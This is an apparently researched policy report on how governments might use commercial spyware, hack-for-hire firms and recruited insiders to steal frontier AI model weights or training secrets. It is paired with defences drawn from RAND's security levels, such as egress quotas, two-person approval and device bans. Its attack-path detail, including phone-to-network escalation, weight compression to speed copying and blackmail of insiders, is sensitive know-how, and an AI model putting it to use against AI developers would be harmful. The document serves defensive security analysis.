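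On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, adopted a second set of guidelines, this time for companies. Under the guidelines, vendors should vet their customers and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines set no penalty for vendors that ignore them, so governments would have to apply pressure through what they buy and which exports they license.

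Human rights groups had wanted more. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Natalia Krapiva of Access Now says campaigners had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor shut down a product that a customer was misusing. Such a switch could help an AI company if the vendor learned of an attack in time. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that there is no clear way to track what countries have done to carry out either agreement.

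So far they seem to have done little. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, an industry study by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, found little evidence that any country had changed its behaviour after signing the states' code. Seven of the signatories, including the United States, France and Italy, still host spyware companies or their infrastructure.

Israel, the home of NSO, and India, the home of the best-known hack-for-hire firms, were not taking part in the Pall Mall Process as of July 2026, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). Techdirt reports that members of the US Congress asked the Commerce Secretary in September 2026 to blacklist Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire firm, but many of the people who learned the trade there left for other companies long ago.

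Stricter rules would also meet resistance from the states that depend most on this market. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher in Berlin, told Panagiotopoulos that governments with weaker intelligence agencies see these tools as important to national security and are unlikely to accept outside checks on them. Korzak (2026) adds in *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware* that limits on sales can look like an attempt by states that make their own tools to stop others from getting them. Governments both license spyware exports and buy spyware themselves, so they have mixed motives for restricting it.

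Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* predicts that the industry will split, with some vendors serving the countries that signed and others serving governments likely to abuse the tools. If so, the second group of vendors would have less to lose by angering the United States.

### Would a vendor refuse an attack on an American AI company?

A vendor whose product turned up on phones at OpenAI or Anthropic could expect a strong American response. This may be the best reason to think the vendor would refuse to let a customer attack such a company, though no public case has tested the idea.

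Losing American goodwill hurts a spyware vendor's business. Chin-Rothmann notes that the 2021 blacklisting stopped NSO from freely buying the iPhones and computers it uses to look for flaws. Israeli officials reportedly lobbied against the listing, a sign that Israel also cares how Washington treats its vendors. Paragon probably has even more to lose than NSO, since it has an American owner and has sold to an American agency.

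Vendors sometimes refuse sales. Chin-Rothmann writes that NSO rejected about $300 million in new sales between May 2020 and April 2021 because of concerns about the buyers. But a vendor that vets governments before a sale still has to notice what they do afterward. The Polish and Intellexa cases suggest that vendors can often see a good deal of their customers' activity. However, a phone number or IP address doesn't show that its owner works on AI. The vendor would have to look that up, unless a general rule such as NSO's block on American numbers already covered the phone.

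Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent. WhatsApp won its case against NSO, but the damages were small and its attempt to have NSO held in contempt failed. An appeals court revived Salvadoran journalists' claim against NSO, but an American court dismissed it again in September 2026. The journalists plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

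Customers of NSO and Intellexa have also targeted American officials despite the risk, and Project Raven collected Americans' emails despite the UAE's promise. A vendor that discovers such an attack can end the service, but by then the customer may already have the messages it wanted. Saudi Arabia's experience suggests that the cut-off may not last if the vendor's home government values the customer.

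Intermediaries make it harder to refuse a buyer, though less so for a full spyware licence. Ten resellers have helped sell Pegasus to governments, and some in Mexico wrote vague contracts that concealed the product and NSO's part in the sale. Such contracts hide a purchase from the public and perhaps from regulators, but NSO would probably still know who the customer is because its staff install the servers. The maker of an exploit that has passed through three brokers, however, may not know who is using it.

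Once an exploit has been resold, its maker can no longer refuse a customer. Trenchant had no say in who used the tools that Williams stole. Operation Zero is already under American sanctions, so it has little goodwill left to protect.

The fear of losing access probably restrains customers more than vendors' vigilance does. Many governments use Pegasus against criminals and terrorists at home, and they could lose a system worth millions of dollars if caught using it on an American AI company. A government might accept that risk for a few researchers' messages if it expected to get them quickly. It could also pay a hack-for-hire firm $20,000 to try the researchers' mailboxes first, without risking its Pegasus licence.

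## How far a hacked phone or mailbox leads towards model weights

A government might well use commercial spyware to read an AI engineer's phone if the vendor doesn't stop it, or it could pay a hack-for-hire firm to break into the engineer's mailbox. Neither would contain a frontier model's weights, so to steal them the government would have to use that access to get into the company's network, then reach the servers that store the weights and copy terabytes of data out. Commercial tools help most at the start, and the government has to supply more of the skill itself at each later stage.

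### From the phone to a work account

How much an operator gains from phone spyware depends largely on whether the engineer uses the phone for work. If the phone has company email and chat, the operator can read them and may be able to copy the tokens that keep the phone logged in, as Project Raven's operators did. If the engineer keeps work off the phone, the operator has to find another way into the company's systems.

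A hacked phone's microphone might reveal an employee's password. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's research on protecting weights, says that a phone can be used to work out a password from the sound of typing on a nearby computer, because each key sounds slightly different. Many companies also send the second login code to the employee's phone, so a single hacked phone could reveal both. The buyer would need software that recognises keystrokes by sound, and no public evidence suggests that NSO or Intellexa sells it.

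If the company requires a hardware security key, the password and code are not enough to log in. The key should be a separate device, because spyware that controls a phone might be able to interfere with a passkey stored on that phone.

Attackers can also get in through employees' home computers. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a patch more than two years earlier.

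An AI company can give staff in sensitive roles separate work phones with Lockdown Mode turned on, the Apple setting that makes the Coruna kit stop. Lockdown Mode disables some convenient features, which people tolerate more easily on a phone they use only for work. It may not protect against every future exploit.

The company can also refuse access to phones with old software. At SL2, RAND allows seven days to install a security update on a personal device, and at SL3 only two days for a critical one. At SL3, personal phones must stay off the company network or meet the same security rules as work devices. The update deadlines would stop most second-hand exploits, but not a vendor's working zero-day.

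### From one account into the company network

In 2022, an attacker used one Uber employee's login to reach a security tool that could run code on other Uber machines. The attacker had tricked the employee into giving up a password and approving the second login step. According to RAND, the attacker got in by targeted phishing alone. A hack-for-hire firm can supply the first login, but it usually delivers a copied mailbox. The buyer would also need someone who can explore a company's network without being detected.

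An AI company's own assistants could make that exploration easier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show employees material they aren't permitted to open. An intruder using an employee's account could obtain the same material. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let an attacker extract code and passwords from private repositories. The obvious defence is to give the assistant no more access than the person using it.

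Google's figures on zero-days suggest that spyware vendors and strong states usually attack different things. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and linked 42 of them to a type of attacker. Spyware vendors and their customers used 15 and probably another three, while state espionage groups used 12 and probably another three. Criminals certainly or probably used the other nine. 2025 was the first year Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to state espionage groups.

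The vendors concentrated on phones and browsers. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state groups hit security products and "edge" devices, such as the routers and firewalls that connect a company's network to the internet. These devices are much closer to the servers that hold model weights than an engineer's phone. They also rarely run the monitoring software that would catch an intruder on a laptop. A Pegasus customer therefore gets excellent exploits for phones rather than for the devices nearer the weights.

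The contrast may be less sharp than it looks in these figures, which cover only discovered attacks. Charrier and colleagues think investigators miss many attacks on edge devices, and they could not attribute more than half of the zero-days to an attacker.

Some vendors, including Candiru in Israel and Memento Labs in Italy, have also offered spyware for Windows computers. A hacked work laptop would bring a buyer much closer to the company's servers than a phone. As recently as 2025, a zero-day let attackers break out of the restricted area in which Chrome runs web pages on Windows and take over more powerful programs. But a company usually watches its own laptops closely, whereas it can't inspect employees' private phones. The engineer's laptop also shouldn't hold any weights, because under RAND's SL2, weights stay on servers.

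A state with a few good engineers may not need a vendor to attack edge devices, because many of the flaws in these devices are basic. In a command injection, for example, the device runs the attacker's text as if it were an administrator's instruction. Exploiting such a flaw can be much simpler than corrupting an iPhone's memory, and AI models have made these flaws easier to find.

The state could also wait for someone else to reveal a flaw. Charrier and colleagues report that Chinese groups are exploiting flaws sooner after they become public, and RAND notes that hackers have attacked Fortinet's network devices within days of a patch. RAND's SL2 gives a company 21 days to update such production systems, while SL3 gives it seven for critical updates. If a company takes the full 21 days, a government that has not bought a zero-day could still break into its network.

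China's hackers have already used this kind of access against technology companies. In a 2025 campaign with malware called BRICKSTORM, they targeted intellectual property that may have included source code and development documents. Google thinks the hackers could use this material to find new flaws in the victims' products.

### RAND's estimates of success

RAND asked its experts how likely attackers at each level of operational capacity were to succeed with each of 38 methods. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The scores below are the most relevant to a state that buys spyware or hacking services.

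| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual zero-days, found or bought | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access after a first break-in | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent among job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

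Experts counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights. A score of 5 for phishing therefore doesn't mean that phishing would be enough to get them. Breaking into a random device with no useful permissions did not count, so many phone hacks would fail by this measure.

The scores are also based on an average technology company with SL1 protection. A developer that requires security keys should do much better against phishing than the table implies. But the scores date from 2024, before AI models became so good at finding flaws. RAND also warned that the scores might underestimate attackers, because the most advanced operations rarely become public.

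The expert estimates in RAND (2024) are rough opinions, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but much less about spying through people. Access to zero-days at scale was one of the most disputed items, and it is the one that matters most for judging what a state can buy.

### Where rented tools put a state on the scale

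The experts gave OC3 attackers a 60 to 80% chance of success with individual zero-days, so a state that buys one gains little that a good criminal group doesn't already have. The gap between OC3 and OC4 is much larger for zero-days at scale, where OC3 scores 2 and OC4 scores 4. RAND illustrates this with two attackers, one with two zero-days and one with 50. Monitoring software and a second line of defence may stop the attacker with two, but the attacker with 50 can break the monitoring software too, and then the next barrier.

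Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that attackers use zero-days to enter a network, move around it, get past the protections around the weights and stay hidden. A phone exploit chain may contain several zero-days, but they all serve to break into the phone and would be useless against the company's servers.

Strong states have ways to get zero-days besides finding or buying them. China requires researchers to report flaws to the government before they tell the company whose product is affected. A mid-tier state could pass the same law, but with few security researchers at home it would receive few reports. RAND found market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million per exploit in 2024. At $1 million each, 50 exploits would cost $50 million, five times the whole budget for an OC4 operation. The state would also have to find sellers with exploits for the software the AI company uses, and replace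 exploits that stopped working.

RAND warns against judging an attack by such prices, since a state that already has a browser exploit that sells for $500,000 can use it again for very little. This is also true of rented spyware. A government that has already paid millions of dollars for Pegasus for counterterrorism can add an AI engineer as one of its 15 simultaneous targets for almost nothing, provided that the licence allows targets abroad and NSO doesn't object. But the government can spread the cost of a server exploit in this way only if it has other targets for the exploit and people who can use it.

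A mid-tier state with a Pegasus licence is therefore close to OC4 when it attacks a phone, but no better than OC3 when it attacks a company's servers, and perhaps worse if it has no experienced hackers. Hiring a team like Project Raven's would bring it closer to OC4 on servers too, but it would still be far from OC5. Rented tools also add little to a state's ability to place an agent in a company, because it needs a competent intelligence service of its own for that.

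RAND designed SL3 partly with buyers of this kind in mind. It tells companies at that level to assume attackers may have zero-days, and to maintain two independent layers of security so that the weights stay protected if one fails. SL4 requires four layers because OC4 attackers may have many zero-days. SL3 should therefore protect reasonably well against a state that buys the occasional exploit, but not against one that can buy dozens.

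Developers have not always aimed to stop such a state. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy included an ASL-3 security standard meant to resist criminal groups, corporate spies and state programs that attack many targets with known methods, but not state programs that single out the company with novel attack chains. The standard would not have covered a government that aimed a rented zero-click chain at Anthropic's staff, even if that government's own hackers were mediocre. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended protection in line with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model could do.

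### The servers that hold the weights

By this stage the purchased phone tools are of little direct use. The attacker has to find the weights, get permission to read them or break the system that checks permissions, and avoid being noticed. Stolen messages might reveal the names of the right servers and the people in charge of them, but everything else depends on the buyer's own hackers or on exploits for server software.

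The AI software itself might be a weak point for those hackers to exploit. Nevo said the software that companies use to train models and monitor the training is shockingly insecure, partly because the industry develops it in such a hurry. Some of it comes with a warning that it isn't meant for secure environments. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 60 to 80% chance of finding a useful flaw in it, the same chance they gave OC4 attackers.

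Companies can make a stolen login less useful by limiting what it allows. At SL3, even authorised users can reach the weights only through software that runs the model and returns limited results. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that several people, including a senior executive, should approve each copy.

A rule that requires two people to approve changes is particularly useful against a hacked laptop. If an attacker uses spyware to act as an engineer and submit code that would send the weights elsewhere, a colleague still has to approve the code before it runs. The rule works only if no emergency option skips the approval and nobody can edit the files directly.

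The attacker could hack the colleague as well. To make this harder, SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and approving it. An intruder who controls both laptops then can't propose and approve a change overnight, and other employees have time to notice it.

A company can also set traps. It might put a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, with an alarm that goes off when anyone opens the file. Many of RAND's experts thought such traps were ineffective. The traps may work better against an inexperienced buyer than against a leading intelligence service, which would be more likely to expect them.

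The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought this was unnecessary or would slow research too much. Better software for working with the weights eases this tradeoff because fewer people need direct access.

### Copying two terabytes

An attacker who can read the weights still has to move them. For example, copying a two-terabyte file over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, so an intruder who started on Friday evening could finish by Sunday afternoon. A faster connection would shorten this, but the larger flow of data would be easier to notice.

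A limit on outgoing data changes the result. At SL3, RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts. At SL4, it suggests a hardware-enforced annual limit on all connections combined, which might be 5% of the size of the weights. Hardware enforcement matters because an attacker with enough zero-days could switch off a limit that exists only in software.

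The thief may not need the whole file, however. Models often work reasonably well when each weight is stored in four bits. If the original uses 16 bits, the compressed copy would be a quarter of the size. RAND adds that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions would shrink a two-terabyte file to 125 gigabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 125 gigabytes |
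|---|---|---|
| None, at 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | Under 3 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a month, one hijacked account | 167 years | About 10 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month, all 50 accounts hijacked | 3 years and 4 months | 2.5 months |
| 5% of the full file each year, all connections together | 20 years | 15 months |

These figures show why a company should limit the total copied as well as the amount copied through each account, and why a limit based on the full file size can be too high. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. The 5% limit would then allow ten gigabytes a year, and copying 125 gigabytes would take more than 12 years.

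Strict limits on outgoing data are hard to combine with selling access to a model. A server that sends out 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each, produces roughly 126 gigabytes of text a year, which is more than the 5% limit would allow for a two-terabyte model. RAND's experts argued about this defence more than about most others. Some called it incredibly useful and thought it need not hamper legitimate work, while others said it would be ineffective and harmful. A developer could set very strict limits for the copies that researchers work with and looser ones, with closer monitoring, for the servers that answer customers.

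### Research secrets

None of these limits protects a training method. An hour of conversation about one, at 150 words a minute, comes to about 9,000 words, or roughly 55 kilobytes of text. The two-terabyte file is about 36 million times as large. Spyware that recorded the conversation would also send it over the phone's own connection, where the company's limits don't apply.

Hacking a phone can therefore be enough when the target is a research secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an attacker doesn't have to steal any files if a hacked phone, headset or conference system can pick up people's conversations about the work. They consider the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of most current language models, compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

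Written details of how a company trains its models build up in email attachments, chat logs, draft conference papers and abandoned projects. The company can reduce the number of copies but can hardly collect them all on one guarded server, as it can with model weights. A stolen mailbox may therefore contain a good description of how a model was trained, even if it doesn't contain the weights.

The buyer also needs people who can pick out the important remarks from hours of recorded meetings. AI can transcribe and summarise the recordings, but a state with few researchers of its own may not know which methods are new or how to test them. Some secrets also lose their value within weeks. Spyware that keeps working for months would therefore be much more useful than a single stolen mailbox, because the buyer could follow the research as it changed.

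Most of the defences restrict what people can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels, and at level 2 they tell companies to share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, the company forbids the use of personal devices for AI research and locks down email on phones. An engineer could follow both level 3 rules and still bring a hacked personal phone to a meeting. Level 4 is the first to ban outside devices from secure research areas, and it also restricts foreign travel and remote work.

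Many researchers would dislike working this way. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly accepted that strong measures were expensive but necessary against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the cost. Leaving phones outside the most sensitive meetings is much cheaper than the rest of level 4, and it removes the main advantage that Pegasus would give a spy.

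### From phone data to an insider

A hacked phone can also help a government find an employee who will help it reach the weights. Years of messages may reveal debts, an affair, a sick relative, or anger at a manager. They also show whom the owner trusts and what the owner believes.

A recruiter could use stolen private messages to blackmail an employee, but may not need to threaten anyone. RAND notes that spies can hide who they are and choose a story to suit the target. The recruiter would learn which story to use from the employee's messages. An employee who thinks that AI is advancing too fast might help someone posing as a campaigner for a slowdown. Someone who wants more openness might give documents to a recruiter posing as a journalist.

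Threats can come later. A common technique is to ask an employee for a small favour, such as copying one harmless file, and then tell them that it was a serious offence. The employee must then choose between confessing and doing something worse. A company can make confessing easier by letting staff report an approach without automatically losing their jobs.

RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 60 to 80% chance of success with either bribery or extortion, again assuming a company with SL1 protection. The spyware supplies the private information, but the government also needs a recruiter who can use it. Most states, including many with weak hacking programs, have experience recruiting informants.

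Nevo used a calculation to argue that companies should give very few people access to model weights. Suppose that 50 employees can each copy the weights, and that each has a 98% chance of staying honest. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. If only 20 people can copy the weights, as RAND would allow, the chance of a leak falls to about 33%.

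Requiring two people to approve every copy helps even more. If each of the 20 still has a 2% chance of giving in, the chance that at least two of them do is only about 6%. The 2% is Nevo's illustration, not a measured rate, and the calculation assumes that employees decide independently. A government that reads several employees' phones could look for two who share a grievance or trust each other, which would raise the risk above 6%.
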